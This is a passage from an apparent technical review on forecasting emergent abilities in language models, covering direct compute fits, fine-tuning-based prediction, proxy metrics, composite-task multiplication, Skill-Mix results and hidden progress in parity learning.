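By late 2025 some researchers were skipping the task loss altogether. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, fitted accuracy directly to training compute:

$$-\log Q = \frac{A}{C^{\alpha}}$$

Accuracy on multiple-choice tests was rescaled so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect model scores 1. With four options, an accuracy of 40% becomes $Q = (0.40-0.25)/0.75 = 0.20$. The formula resembles the one OpenAI used for HumanEval, except that it takes the logarithm of the average score instead of averaging the logarithms of the scores on individual problems.

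In one study, researchers trained models with up to 17 billion parameters. They fitted a formula to runs of up to $6 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP and used it to forecast the results of runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The average error was about two percentage points over twelve benchmarks, which included coding and maths as well as multiple choice. The forecast was off by an average of 1.7 points for HumanEval, a coding test, and 5.6 points for GSM8K, a school maths test.

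Krajewski and colleagues also tried the two-stage method on their own runs. Its average error was between four and five points, compared with 1.5 for the direct fit. They think small errors in the predicted loss grow when the S-shaped curve converts that loss into accuracy.

Bhagia and colleagues had reached the opposite conclusion a year earlier. When they predicted accuracy from model and data size in a single step, their average error was more than 30 points. The difference in range may explain part of the disagreement, because their targets had 80 to 200 times the compute of the largest ladder model, while Krajewski and colleagues extrapolated by a factor of only 6.7. Krajewski and colleagues also used only runs that scored at least five percentage points above chance, because lower scores were too noisy.

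This restriction matters a lot for emergent abilities. Suppose that guessing scores zero and that $\alpha$ is 0.3. If a model scores 1%, the formula predicts about 10% with ten times the compute, 31% with a hundred times and 56% with a thousand times. The whole rise follows the formula, but a forecaster who needs scores of at least 5% has to ignore the 1% result. At these tenfold steps, the first score the forecaster can use is 10%.

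Krajewski and colleagues acknowledge that forecasts are reliable only above a certain amount of compute, which differs between tasks, and that scores on composite tasks can still rise in steps. The training data also matters, since another set of models they trained on C4 alone stayed at chance level on code and maths.

The experiments suggest that once accuracy on a task has started to rise, it is often fairly predictable at a few times the scale of existing runs. But Lourie and colleagues found that forecasts made by fitting curves to task scores are often unreliable. Forecasting is harder still when the existing models' scores haven't started to rise.

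### Shared capability axes in public models

Public models already have scores on many benchmarks, and a model that does well on one tends to do well on others. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* uses this pattern to build summary measures of general ability, which serve as shared *capability axes*. A forecaster can place models on these axes and then fit an S-shaped curve to their scores on a new task.

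Two models that both fail the new task can be at different points on an axis because one is better at other things, so position on the axis still varies where the task score is flat. But a forecaster still has to find where the S-shaped curve begins to rise, and can't do this using only models that score at chance. On several tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent, the method worked because some of the weaker models already gave a little information about the rise.

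Pooling models also has drawbacks. Bhagia and colleagues say that a related method, which combines results from different model families, is less accurate for forecasting one particular family. To forecast a future model, a developer must first estimate its position on the axes.

A narrower approach forecasts the score on a hard task from scores on simpler tasks that correlate strongly with it. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* credits this idea to Zhang and colleagues (2024). It is difficult to choose the right simpler tasks before any model can do the hard one. The research organisation METR tries to use the length of the tasks that models can complete as a common scale.

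### Fine-tuning to bring the rise forward

The method that comes closest to forecasting an emergent ability as Wei and colleagues defined it starts from models that all score at about chance level. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) found that *fine-tuning* models, or training them further on solved examples, allows weaker models to begin succeeding at a task. With more examples, even weaker models begin to succeed.

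To turn this into a forecast, Snell and colleagues fine-tuned checkpoints of a small model on different numbers of examples. They then asked at what training loss the score would start to rise if the model had no fine-tuning and saw only the few examples in its prompt. They modelled the score as flat until the loss $L$ falls below a threshold, and rising in a straight line after that:

$$\text{score} = A\,\max(E(D) - L,\, 0) + B$$

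$B$ is the score before the rise and $A$ is the slope. Here $D$ is the number of fine-tuning examples, and the threshold depends on it as

$$E(D) = k\,(\log D)^{\alpha} + C$$

With fewer examples, the model's score begins to rise only at a lower loss. Setting $D$ to the number of examples in the prompt gives the forecast for the ordinary test.

Snell and colleagues tried this on OpenLLaMA, a public family of models. They fitted the formula to checkpoints of the 3-billion-parameter model and compared the forecast with the results of the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models. On all four tasks, the predicted threshold was within 0.1 nats of the actual one, measured in training loss. They then left out the later checkpoints to see how early they could have made a successful forecast.

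| Task | Compute at the actual rise, relative to the best model used for the forecast |
|---|---|
| MMLU | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K | 3.9 times |
| CoLA (judging whether sentences are grammatical) | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.9 times |

The margin of 0.1 in loss can correspond to a large difference in compute. Under the power law of Kaplan and colleagues, lowering the loss from 2.0 to 1.9 takes about 2.8 times as much compute. The figure will differ for other models and data, but a forecast could count as successful and still be wrong by a factor comparable to the distances in the table. The GSM8K results were also somewhat erratic. As Snell and colleagues left out more checkpoints, one forecast fell just outside the margin, but another made with even fewer checkpoints was successful.

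The method forecasts where a score starts to rise. Snell and colleagues chose the bent line to find that point and didn't intend it to predict later scores. They contrast their range of about four times the compute with the factor of 1,000 that OpenAI achieved on HumanEval problems that small models could already sometimes solve.

Snell and colleagues made one forecast for a model larger than any they could test. On APPS, a set of difficult programming problems, Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters all solved less than 0.2% of the problems. After fine-tuning these models, they predicted that a Llama 2 model would start to succeed at about 325 billion parameters, with a likely range of 250 to 500 billion. Nobody can check this forecast without a larger model trained on the same data.

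It isn't clear why fine-tuning works. It might help a model learn an ability faster, or it might only bring out one that the model already had but didn't use. Snell and colleagues warn that it may help less when a model has to combine many skills, such as when it carries out long tasks as an agent. Fine-tuning might then not shift the rise in scores far enough to be visible in today's models.

### Scoring a model on an expert's solution

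A model that can't solve a problem may still predict parts of a good solution. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) use this to get a signal from such models. They feed the model a worked solution and, at each token, record the probabilities it gives to the possible next tokens. The test takes little compute because the model doesn't have to generate anything.

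They calculate ten measures from these probabilities, such as whether the expert's next token is among the model's five most likely ones. They average each measure over the solution in eight ways, some of which give more weight to rare tokens or to places where the model is uncertain. This produces 80 possible proxies. The expert can be a person or a stronger model, but was always a stronger model in these experiments.

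Patel and colleagues first used the proxies to rank 18 existing models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. Using six hard tests of maths, science, programming and professional knowledge, they trained a ranking formula on scores from four of the tests and a random 60% of the models, then used it to rank all 18 models on the two remaining tests. The average rank correlation with the true order was 0.81, where 1 would be a perfect match. Ranking the models by their loss on general web text gave only 0.36. The best single proxy chosen in the same way gave 0.54, so much of the gain came from combining several proxies.

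These are good results for someone choosing between models, but they aren't forecasts of a new ability. All 18 models already existed, and the ranking formula was fitted using the actual scores of many of them on other tests. A ranking also doesn't show how high the scores are, since scores of 2%, 3% and 4% give the same ranking as 10%, 50% and 90%.

A second experiment used tiny models to choose training data for a larger one. Other researchers had trained models on each of 25 collections of text, and the experiment tested whether tiny models could predict which collections would produce the best billion-parameter models. The best proxy put more than 85% of pairs of collections in the right order, using about a hundred-thousandth of the larger model's compute. Getting similar results from the small models' test scores took about 10,000 times as much compute as the proxy. Again, the proxy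 predicted only the order of the larger models.

The experiment closest to a score forecast followed a single training run. Patel and colleagues used checkpoints from the first 80,000 steps of OLMo-3-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, to predict its accuracy after 1.4 million steps, which took about 18 times as much training compute. Over ten multiple-choice tests, the average error was 2.4 percentage points with their proxies, compared with 5.9 with the loss on web text and 5.5 with compute alone.

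The errors behind these averages varied widely between tests. The proxies were off by only 0.1 points on MMLU but by 6.9 on OpenBookQA, a small science test, where the forecast from compute was almost exact. The loss or compute gave the best forecast on five of the ten tests. Every error was measured on only the final checkpoint of one run, so a very small error may be partly luck.

On the hard tests they used for ranking, Patel and colleagues extrapolated the proxies to about four times the compute. The proxies followed smooth curves, with an average error of about 3% of their range. That is good evidence that the trend continues within a run, but it doesn't show what accuracy corresponds to the new values, so they haven't shown that they can forecast accuracy on these tests. They also say it is an open question whether the same curves hold across models of different sizes, which a developer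 would need to know before training a larger model.

Choosing among 80 proxies is also difficult, because the best one for ranking models wasn't the best for choosing data or for forecasting, and the right choice may depend on which other scores are available. The method also needs a worked solution, which may not exist for a task that nobody has solved. Even when there is one, the solution alone doesn't show which steps will limit a model's performance.

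### What each method needs in advance

The methods that have forecast accuracy most precisely use models that already succeed some of the time. Fine-tuning and expert solutions can get useful measurements from weaker models, but fine-tuning has predicted where accuracy starts to rise only up to about two to four times the compute used to train those models, and expert solutions have mostly been used to rank models. The table lists what a forecaster must already have for each method.

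| Method | Small models above chance | Answer options | Reference solution | Many public models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's pass-rate forecast | Yes, at least one success per problem | No | No, but a way to check answers | No |
| PassUntil | Yes, though successes can be very rare | No, and guessing must score about zero | Only for the hardest problems | No |
| Task loss, then accuracy | Yes, enough to fit the S-shaped curve | Yes | The right option | No, though Meta used older models |
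| Direct fit to compute | Yes, by at least five points | No | No, but a way to check answers | No |
| Shared capability axes | Yes, at least some of the public models | No | No | Yes |
| Fine-tuning | No | No | Yes, at least a few hundred solved examples | No |
| Expert solutions, for ranking models | No | No | Yes | Yes, with scores on similar tests |
| Expert solutions, for forecasting a run | Yes, in the early checkpoints | No, but tested only with them | Yes | No |

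## Why tasks that need several skills at once improve late and steeply

A model succeeds at a *composite task* only if it performs several skills or steps correctly. To book the cheapest flight, for example, it has to find the flights, read the prices, add the baggage fees and compare the totals. A mistake in one step usually makes the result wrong, so a model can improve at every step for a long time before it books many flights correctly.

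Long answers scored by exact match improve in a similar way, but their tokens are visible, and the model gives each one a probability. The units of a composite task are skills or decisions, which may not appear in the output. The length of an answer doesn't show how many decisions it needs, since the name of an airline can depend on five, while a memorised poem of 200 words may depend on one. Skills also differ in difficulty and can depend on each other. Edit distance doesn't measure partial success on these tasks, because a wrong airline is no closer to correct if its name is similar to the right one.

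### Multiplying the steps

Let $p_i$ be the chance that step $i$ succeeds, given that all the earlier steps have succeeded. A task with $k$ steps then succeeds with probability

$$P = p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_k$$

This follows from the definition of conditional probability and needs no further assumption. However, a forecaster who tests each skill separately and puts those success rates into the formula is assuming independence. That assumption may be wrong, because a model may perform a skill better or worse within a larger task.

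If all ten skills in a task become 5% more reliable, $P$ rises by 63% ($1.05^{10} \approx 1.63$). Improving only one of them by 5% raises $P$ by 5%.

A single weak skill can hold back the whole task. With four skills at a success rate of 0.95 and a fifth at 0.02, the task succeeds 1.6% of the time. Perfecting the four good skills would raise this to only 2%, but bringing the weak one up to 0.95 would raise it to 77%. The task's curve then has nearly the same shape as the weak skill's, so a jump in task performance may come from a jump in one skill.

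### Fifty steps at two speeds

How steeply a composite task improves also depends on how fast its steps improve. For example, a task might have 50 equally hard steps, with the loss on each step, $-\ln p$, starting at 0.1. In the table, each tenfold increase in compute either halves this loss or reduces it by 11%, the rate at which the loss on general text falls under the power law of Kaplan and colleagues.

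| Training compute | Each step, loss halves | Whole task | Each step, loss falls 11% | Whole task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.5% | 0.7% | 90.5% | 0.7% |
| 10 | 95.1% | 8% | 91.5% | 1.2% |
| 100 | 97.5% | 29% | 92.4% | 1.9% |
| 1,000 | 98.8% | 54% | 93.2% | 2.9% |

Multiplication produces something like an emergent ability only at the faster rate. At the slower rate, a model would need about 18 tenfold increases in compute to reach 54% on the task.

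When the loss on each step follows a power law in compute, extra steps delay success without making the curve steeper on a logarithmic compute axis, just as extra tokens do under exact match. Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* plots the chance that $k$ coins all land heads against the chance for a single coin, and that curve does get sharper as $k$ grows. The two results don't conflict, because the horizontal axis of that plot is the success rate of one step, not compute.

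In the faster case, the success rate on individual steps is a good smooth proxy, because it is easy to measure even when models almost never complete the whole task. To use it, a forecaster must first identify the steps, which is often difficult before any model has done the task.

### Shared failures and second attempts

When failures share a cause, a model completes a composite task more often than the product of its success rates on the separate steps would imply. Suppose a model gets each of 50 steps right 99% of the time. If failures are independent, it completes the task 61% of the time. If it fails only when it misreads the instructions, and then gets every step wrong, it completes the task 99% of the time. If it never gets more than one step wrong in the same attempt, it completes the task only 50% of the time.

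Checking can help even more. Say that a model notices a failed step with probability $c$ and gets one chance to redo it. Each step then succeeds with probability

$$p' = p + (1-p)\,c\,p$$

At the table's 90.5% success rate per step, a model that notices half its mistakes would complete about 7% of the 50-step tasks instead of 0.7%. That gain is almost as large as the one from ten times the compute in the faster case. If the model noticed 90% of its mistakes, it would complete about 41%. A model that suddenly became good at checking its work could therefore go from almost never succeeding to succeeding fairly often, and measuring only its first attempts at each step would not predict the change.

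Repeating the whole task also works if there is a way to recognise a correct result. If each attempt succeeds 0.7% of the time, there is about a 50% chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts will succeed. This approach suits programming tasks with automatic tests much better than tasks where the first mistake can't be undone.

### What happens in long runs of simple steps

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, begin with equal, independent steps and no correction of mistakes. They rearrange the product formula to give the number of steps $H_s$ at which a model's success rate falls to $s$:

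$$H_s \approx \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

For a success rate of one half, a model can complete about 7 steps at $p = 0.9$, 69 at 0.99 and 693 at 0.999. The paper then tested how far real models depart from these assumptions.

The task was deliberately easy. The prompt contained a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. In each turn the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. The model didn't have to plan or remember facts from training, so the test isolated the ability to keep carrying out a known procedure.

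The test covered seven models from two public families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters. All except the two smallest did the first step almost perfectly. Yet even the best model had made a mistake in more than half of its runs by the 15th turn, as the formula predicts for a model that gets about 95.5% of steps right. Larger models lasted considerably more turns, although first-step accuracy alone would hardly have distinguished them.

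Accuracy also fell from turn to turn. Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model added the new number correctly to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong, so carried-over errors don't explain the decline. They rewrote the conversation history to contain a chosen share of wrong totals and measured accuracy at turn 100. With an error-free history, smaller models still did worse than at the start, but models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect. With more errors in the history, accuracy fell even in these large models. A model becomes more likely to make mistakes when the history contains its earlier ones, an effect the researchers call *self-conditioning*.

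Self-conditioning, in which a mistake makes later steps less reliable, can't reduce the chance of a flawless run because it begins only after the first mistake. It matters when a model could still recover, because it makes recovery harder. It can also make a forecast too low if the forecaster uses average accuracy over all steps. For example, a model that gets 99% of steps right until its first mistake and 80% afterwards would complete 61% of 50-step tasks without error. Its average accuracy over all steps would be about 95%, and putting that into the product formula gives only 8%.

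Training models to write out their reasoning before answering removed self-conditioning, which increasing scale had not done. At turn 100, these *thinking models* were about as accurate when every earlier total was wrong as when all of them were right. They could also do far more in one turn. The large model DeepSeek-V3 couldn't reliably add even four numbers from the dictionary when it answered directly, while R1, its thinking version, could add more than 100. A forecast based on larger and larger models that answered directly would have missed this improvement.

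Among the thinking models of 2025, GPT-5 could add 2,176 numbers in one turn with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet. If errors were independent, GPT-5 would make about one error in 10,000 steps and Claude 4 Sonnet about one in 1,900. Both would score above 99.9% on single steps, so a tester would need many thousands of single-step questions to tell them apart.

Telling a model to check its work helped less than the formula for second attempts might suggest. Some models improved at first, but the extra text filled their context sooner, and their performance then collapsed. The thinking models hardly benefited, partly because they made arithmetic mistakes while checking. Taking a majority vote over several answers helped only a little. Removing old turns from the context helped a lot, but this works only when a task doesn't depend on what happened much earlier.

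Self-conditioning is harder to measure in realistic tasks, where people can disagree about which step was wrong. Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures from three tests of AI agents and estimated that 20% to 48% of the failures, depending on the test, resembled self-conditioning.

### Image models that learn colour last

Researchers can study composite tasks more directly if they choose the component skills themselves. Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023) did this in *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively* with diffusion models, which generate an image by gradually removing noise. Each image showed one object that varied in shape (circle or triangle), colour (red or blue) and size (large or small). The 5,000 training images covered four of the eight combinations, a large red circle and three others that each changed one of its properties. They included no small blue triangles,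 which differ in two properties from the nearest training example.

After each pass through the training data, the researchers asked the model for 50 images of each combination. Three simple classifiers estimated the probabilities that an image had the right shape, colour and size, and the score was the product of these probabilities. The model produced roughly the right shapes and sizes by the 4th pass, but at the 10th it was still strongly biased towards red, the more common colour. Around the 20th pass, it began to use blue correctly in unseen combinations that differed from the training data in one property. It could not draw a small blue triangle until around the 40th pass, when its score on that combination rose suddenly.

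An additive score, which gives separate credit for each property, rose much more smoothly. It looked encouraging because it gave credit for shape and size, but the model still failed to draw small blue triangles until it learned to control the colour. The smoother rise therefore doesn't show that the jump came only from the scoring.

The researchers defined the score as a product, though, so the multiplication isn't a finding. Their results show which skill developed late and how much that delay affected the overall score. The researchers suggest that the same mechanism partly explains why models gain abilities suddenly as they get larger. Their experiment followed training time and didn't vary model size, so it can't test that claim.

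Okawa and colleagues also give a simple formula for learning over time. If a model has a chance $q$ of learning each of $n$ skills at every training step, and never forgets one, it has learned them all by step $t$ with probability

$$P = \left(1-(1-q)^t\right)^n$$

With $q = 0.01$, this reaches 50% after about 69 steps for one skill, 269 for ten and 495 for a hundred. Learning many skills takes only moderately longer than learning a few because the model learns them all at the same time.

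Whether adding skills makes the rise steeper depends on the axis. For one skill, the probability goes from 10% to 90% between about step 10 and step 229. For a hundred skills, it does so between about step 376 and step 682, which takes about 306 steps instead of 219. On a logarithmic axis, the rise for a hundred skills is far steeper, because $t$ increases by a factor of less than 2 instead of about 22. Adding skills steepens the logarithmic curve in this example, unlike in the 50-step one, because the chance of still lacking a skill falls exponentially, which is faster than any power law.

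The experiment predicted the order in which combinations would appear, but not when. Combinations closer to the training data generally came first. The pattern partly held for photographs of faces, where the properties were gender, smiling and hair colour. One unseen combination appeared before some that were in the training data, which the researchers attribute to the larger number of women in the photographs. If some properties are much more common than others, the number of changed properties is therefore not enough to predict even the order.

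### Predicting a transition in an artificial language

In *A Percolation Model of Emergence*, Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2024) came closer to predicting when a jump would happen. They trained a small transformer on an artificial language with a grammar and rules about which words belong together, so that a man can walk but a telephone can't. The language had 900 *entities*, such as men and telephones, and 18,000 *properties*, such as being tall or able to walk, both divided equally among ten classes. Each entity could have a random 15% of the properties in its class.

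The model learned to write sentences freely (80% of the training data), to put scrambled sentences back in order (10%) and to write sentences containing given words (10%). Each *iteration*, or training update, used new sentences, so more iterations also meant more data. The researchers measured grammar, word combinations and performance on each task, and averaged the results over three seeds.

The model learned grammar within about 100 iterations. At around 1,000 iterations, just as its grammar reached its best level so far, it went from almost never choosing compatible subjects, verbs and objects to nearly always doing so. Soon afterwards, it improved suddenly at both unscrambling sentences and writing them from given words. The loss dropped too, so strict grading didn't cause the sudden improvement.

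These tasks improved together because they need the same knowledge of the language. Measuring their success rates separately would hide this connection, and multiplying the rates as if the skills were independent would count the same obstacle twice. Lubana and colleagues define emergence partly as several tasks improving together when a model learns a structure they share. By testing for that structure, a forecaster could learn that the tasks depending on it are about to improve, but the warning might be short because the structure can appear suddenly.

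The model took much longer to learn which adjectives could describe which entities. At first it seemed to rely on pairs it had seen, but those alone could give an accuracy of only about 15%, or 20% at most. After roughly 10,000 iterations its accuracy began to climb faster and eventually reached 30–35%, so it must also have accepted some valid pairs it had never seen.

The researchers used *percolation theory*, which describes how scattered connections join into a large network, to explain the change. Each entity and each property is a dot, and a line joins any two that have occurred together. If the model has read that a man walks, that a man is stoic and that a lawyer walks, there is a path from "lawyer" through "walks" and "man" to "stoic", and the model could infer that a lawyer can be stoic. When there are few lines, most dots belong to small separate groups. Past a certain number of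 lines, one large group forms and many inferences become possible at once.

For randomly placed lines, this happens when the number of lines reaches about

$$\sqrt{|E|\,|K|}$$

where $|E|$ is the number of entities and $|K|$ the number of properties. Each class in the basic experiment has 90 entities and 1,800 properties, so the threshold is about 402 of the 162,000 possible pairs, or one in 400. Because the model sees more pairs as training continues, the theory predicts that the transition should come later in proportion to $\sqrt{|K|}$. Four times as many properties should double the number of iterations it takes.

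The prediction held for the model's choice of adjectives when the researchers varied the number of properties. But the time the model took to learn to unscramble sentences containing those adjectives grew as $|K|^{3/2}$, so with four times as many properties it would take eight times as long. The researchers have no explanation for this. When they doubled the number of entities, the exponent for unscrambling rose to nearly 2, while the exponent for choosing adjectives stayed at one half.

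The theory therefore predicted how the learning of a known structure would shift, but not how the learning of a task that used that structure would. It also gives a proportion rather than a number of iterations, so researchers have to observe the transition in one version of the language before they can predict it in another. And the researchers knew all the rules of the language because they had written them.

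### How many skills a larger model can combine

In *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, Arora and Goyal (2023) try to analyze combined skills without naming individual ones. They assume that every piece of text requires $k$ skills, drawn at random from a very long list. For example, understanding a sentence about city councillors who refuse demonstrators a permit "because they feared violence" requires knowledge of politics and of cause and effect, and the ability to work out who "they" are.

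The theory needs a way to connect skills to the training loss. It assumes that one could insert multiple-choice questions into the text, such as "Who feared violence?", and that a model's loss on them would closely track its *excess loss*, the part above the floor that no model can beat. A reader who is certain of the answer has a loss of zero on this question, while a model that can't decide between two options has a loss of 0.69, all of it excess. The theory also takes a scaling law for granted. Arora and Goyal use the one from DeepMind's Chinchilla models:

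$$L(N,D) = 1.61 + \frac{406.4}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{D^{0.28}}$$

If parameters and data both grow tenfold, the two terms that make up the excess loss fall by factors of about 2.2 and 1.9, so the excess roughly halves.

Suppose that one model makes mistakes on 10% of texts and a larger one on 5%. If we join the texts in pairs, the larger model makes mistakes on at most 10% of the pairs. Each pair of texts needs $2k$ random skills, which we can treat as $k$ random pairs of skills. The same mathematical guarantee therefore applies to the larger model on pairs of skills as to the smaller model on single skills. For single skills, the guarantee has the form "at least 80% of skills have an error rate of at most 16%".

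Each time parameters and data both grow tenfold, a model can therefore combine twice as many skills just as well. A model that was good at single skills would be good at pairs after one such increase, at groups of four after two and at groups of eight after three. With 10,000 skills, the training data could contain only a tiny fraction of the possible groups of eight, so the model would have to handle combinations it had never seen.

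By the $6ND$ estimate, growing both parameters and data tenfold takes a hundred times the compute. The doubling also agrees with the product formula, in which halving the loss per step allows twice as many steps at the same success rate. If the loss per step in the 50-step example halved with every hundredfold increase in compute, the success rate would rise from 0.7% to about 3%, 8% and 17% after one, two and three tenfold increases. That rise is steeper than the slow case in the table but much more gradual than the fast one.

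Arora and Goyal use the random links between skills and texts to limit how badly any set of errors can affect most skills, so they don't need to assume that a model's errors are independent. The drawback is that their result is only a lower bound, and real models might learn combinations faster. The result also doesn't identify which skills a model will have. Some skills and combinations may remain unlearned, and the guarantee applies only to text like the training data. Different subjects may improve at different rates that the theory can't predict. A developer therefore can't use it to predict whether the next model will manage a particular task that needs eight particular skills.

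### Skill-Mix

The theory led to *Skill-Mix* (Yu, Kaur and colleagues, 2023), a test with an adjustable number of skills, such as using a metaphor, a red herring or a simple logical inference. The researchers chose 101 skills that have an entry or listing on Wikipedia, and 100 uncommon topics such as sewing and duelling. The model receives $k$ random skills and one topic, and must write a sensible text of at most $k-1$ sentences that shows all the skills. When the researchers tried the version with four skills themselves, they took over seven minutes per question on average.

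GPT-4 graded the answers. The table gives the share of 100 combinations on which a model received full marks.

| Skills | LLaMA-2, 7 billion parameters | LLaMA-2, 13 billion | LLaMA-2, 70 billion | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5% | 22% | 28% | 94% |
| 3 | 0% | 5% | 2% | 68% |
| 4 | 0% | 2% | 0% | 52% |
| 5 | not tested | not tested | not tested | 36% |
| 6 | not tested | not tested | not tested | 29% |

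For these scores, models could revise their first answer, and a combination counted as a success if any of three attempts earned full marks. If the attempts were independent, a score of 28% would correspond to a success rate of about 10% per attempt.

Scores depended heavily on the grader. LLaMA-2's 70-billion-parameter model scored 2% with three skills when GPT-4 graded it, but 47% when it graded itself on a smaller sample. The researchers checked some answers by hand and considered GPT-4 more accurate. In a stricter version of the test, which left out common skills and gave no credit for a skill that the text mentioned by name, GPT-4's score with six skills fell from 29% to 8%.

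The results fit the idea that stronger models can combine more skills, but they don't test the predicted doubling. The prediction requires data and parameters to grow together, and the three LLaMA-2 models had the same training data. OpenAI has not published GPT-4's size, so GPT-4's results can't test the prediction either.

*Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?* (Zhao, Kaur and colleagues, 2024) is a later study with Skill-Mix that fine-tuned the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 model on GPT-4 texts combining up to three skills. It also tested the model on single skills, so its results allow a direct check of the product formula. The third column below shows the single-skill success rate raised to the power of the number of skills combined. The fourth uses the same power, but applies it to the average share of skills that the model showed correctly when it had to combine that many.

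| Skills | Full marks | Predicted from single skills | Predicted from skills in combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96% | 96% | 96% |
| 2 | 65% | 92% | 66% |
| 3 | 33% | 88% | 39% |
| 4 | 15% | 85% | 23% |
| 5 | 6% | 82% | 9% |

Multiplying single-skill success rates greatly overestimates performance on the combined task. A model that can write a metaphor in one sentence may fail to do so when it has two sentences that must also contain a red herring and an inference. Multiplying the skills' success rates from the combined task works much better, but those rates aren't available until somebody has run that task. They also depend on more than skill, because an answer that was incoherent, too long or off topic scored zero for every skill.

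Another comparison suggests that combining skills is partly a skill of its own. The researchers left 48 skills, including those related to logic and common sense, out of all the training texts that combined skills. Fine-tuning on texts with only one skill each, including these 48, raised the model's score on the 48 skills, tested one at a time, from 46% to 87%. If the three skills in a combination were independent, the success rate for three should have risen from about 10% to 66%, but it rose only from 4% to 5%.

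When the training texts also included combinations of two and three other skills, the score for combining three of the 48 skills rose from 5% to 37%, although the single-skill score rose only from 87% to 96%. The model had learned something about combining skills that carried over to combinations it had not been trained on. A forecaster who tracked only the single-skill score would have expected a large improvement in combining skills when there was almost none, and then a small improvement when the combined score rose sharply.

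## Why the parts of an unsolved task are hard to identify in advance

Skill-Mix built its questions from skills chosen in advance, so the skills each question required were known. Developers often have no such list of skills for the abilities they want to forecast. Harvard computer scientist Boaz Barak argued on the blog Windows on Theory in December 2023 that this could leave some abilities unpredictable even if developers can predict the training loss precisely.

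### Barak's argument

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

- Many real tasks, particularly those that involve reasoning, succeed only if all their parts succeed.
- To forecast success on such a task, one has to know its parts and how often a model will get each of them right.
- People often don't know the parts of a task before they have solved it.
- Therefore, a precise forecast of a model's loss may not show which tasks it will solve that a model with a tenth of the compute can't.

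A forecaster can predict performance on some composite tasks without knowing their parts, though Barak implicitly assumes otherwise. If a model books the cheapest flight once in 10,000 attempts, a developer can measure that rate by sampling and extrapolate it without knowing why the other attempts failed. Barak's argument therefore applies mainly to tasks on which success is too rare to measure.

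*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) repeats the argument and adds that, even with a correct list of skills, the forecast works only if progress on each skill is predictable.

A forecaster may not know which parts of a task to measure until it is too late to predict a sudden gain. A smooth measure could still exist, since every part might improve gradually and the product of the parts' scores might track performance on the whole task perfectly.

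### The hurdle jumper

Barak compares a model to an athlete learning to jump a one-metre hurdle. With training, the athlete's jumps get steadily higher, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply. Suppose the jump heights have a standard deviation of 5 cm. With an average of 85 cm, the athlete clears the hurdle about once in 740 attempts. With an average of 95 cm the success rate is 16%, and with 105 cm it is 84%.

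A coach could tell that an athlete was close to clearing a hurdle by measuring the height of the failed jumps, because height is an obvious thing to measure and the coach knows how high the hurdle is. A reasoning task may have neither an obvious measure of progress nor a known threshold. There is no standard way to measure how close a failed proof came to being correct, for example. Training loss does improve steadily, a little like the height of the jumps, but a forecaster doesn't know how low it has to fall until some model has solved the task.

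### Hidden progress on parities

Researchers have found smooth measures behind some sudden jumps by looking inside the network. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) studies *sparse parity*. The input is a string of $n$ values, each +1 or −1, and the correct output is the product of $k$ of them. A network is trained on many inputs with their correct outputs and must learn which $k$ positions matter. If three of 50 positions matter, there are 19,600 possible sets.

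Partial knowledge does not improve accuracy on this task. Someone who has found two of the three positions but guesses the third wrong will give the right output exactly half the time, the same as tossing a coin. In most of the networks that Barak and colleagues trained, the error stayed near 50% for a long time and then fell quickly to zero.

Training does not seem to have found the right set by luck. If each step were an independent random guess, some runs would have succeeded almost immediately, but none did in a million trials. Extremely wide networks would also have found the set proportionally faster if each unit were searching at random on its own, and they did not.

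The networks were improving throughout. At the start of training, the average adjustment to a weight is slightly larger for relevant positions than for irrelevant ones. Barak and colleagues proved this for certain starting weights and found numerical evidence for others. The weights on the relevant positions therefore grew steadily, but this had no visible effect on the loss until those weights were larger than all the others. The researchers also proved that, when the input is long, a simplified network has an error of at least 49% for nearly all of its training.

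The weights on the relevant positions are a smooth measure of progress. But researchers can plot them separately only if they already know the solution to the task, which is the set of relevant positions.

Barak and colleagues also tried a measure that doesn't require the solution, the furthest that any weight $w_i$ has moved from its starting value by step $t$:

$$\rho_t = \max_i |w_{t,i} - w_{0,i}|$$

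Over $t$ training steps, random updates move a weight by a distance that grows roughly as $\sqrt{t}$, while a steady drift grows in proportion to $t$. With 100 times as many steps, the random movement becomes about 10 times as large and the drift 100 times as large. The distance the weights had moved already separated networks that were learning a parity from networks trained on noise while the loss was still flat.

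Tracking how far the weights had moved would have given a real but vague warning that the network was learning something, without showing what it was learning or when the error would fall. The researchers chose this measure because their theory of parity learning suggested it. A language model learns many things at once, so some of its weights would presumably always be drifting.

They also caution that progress measures are easy to find, because they define one as any quantity that helps predict the time remaining. If a program tries all 19,600 sets in a fixed order, the number of sets tried is a progress measure, even though no attempt improves on the one before. That number is useful only because the right set is certain to be on the list.

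### Addition on a clock with 113 hours

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, found their measures by reverse-engineering a trained network. The network had learned addition modulo 113, which means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by 113. For example, 55 + 71 gives 13, because 126 is 13 more than 113 (*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, 2025).

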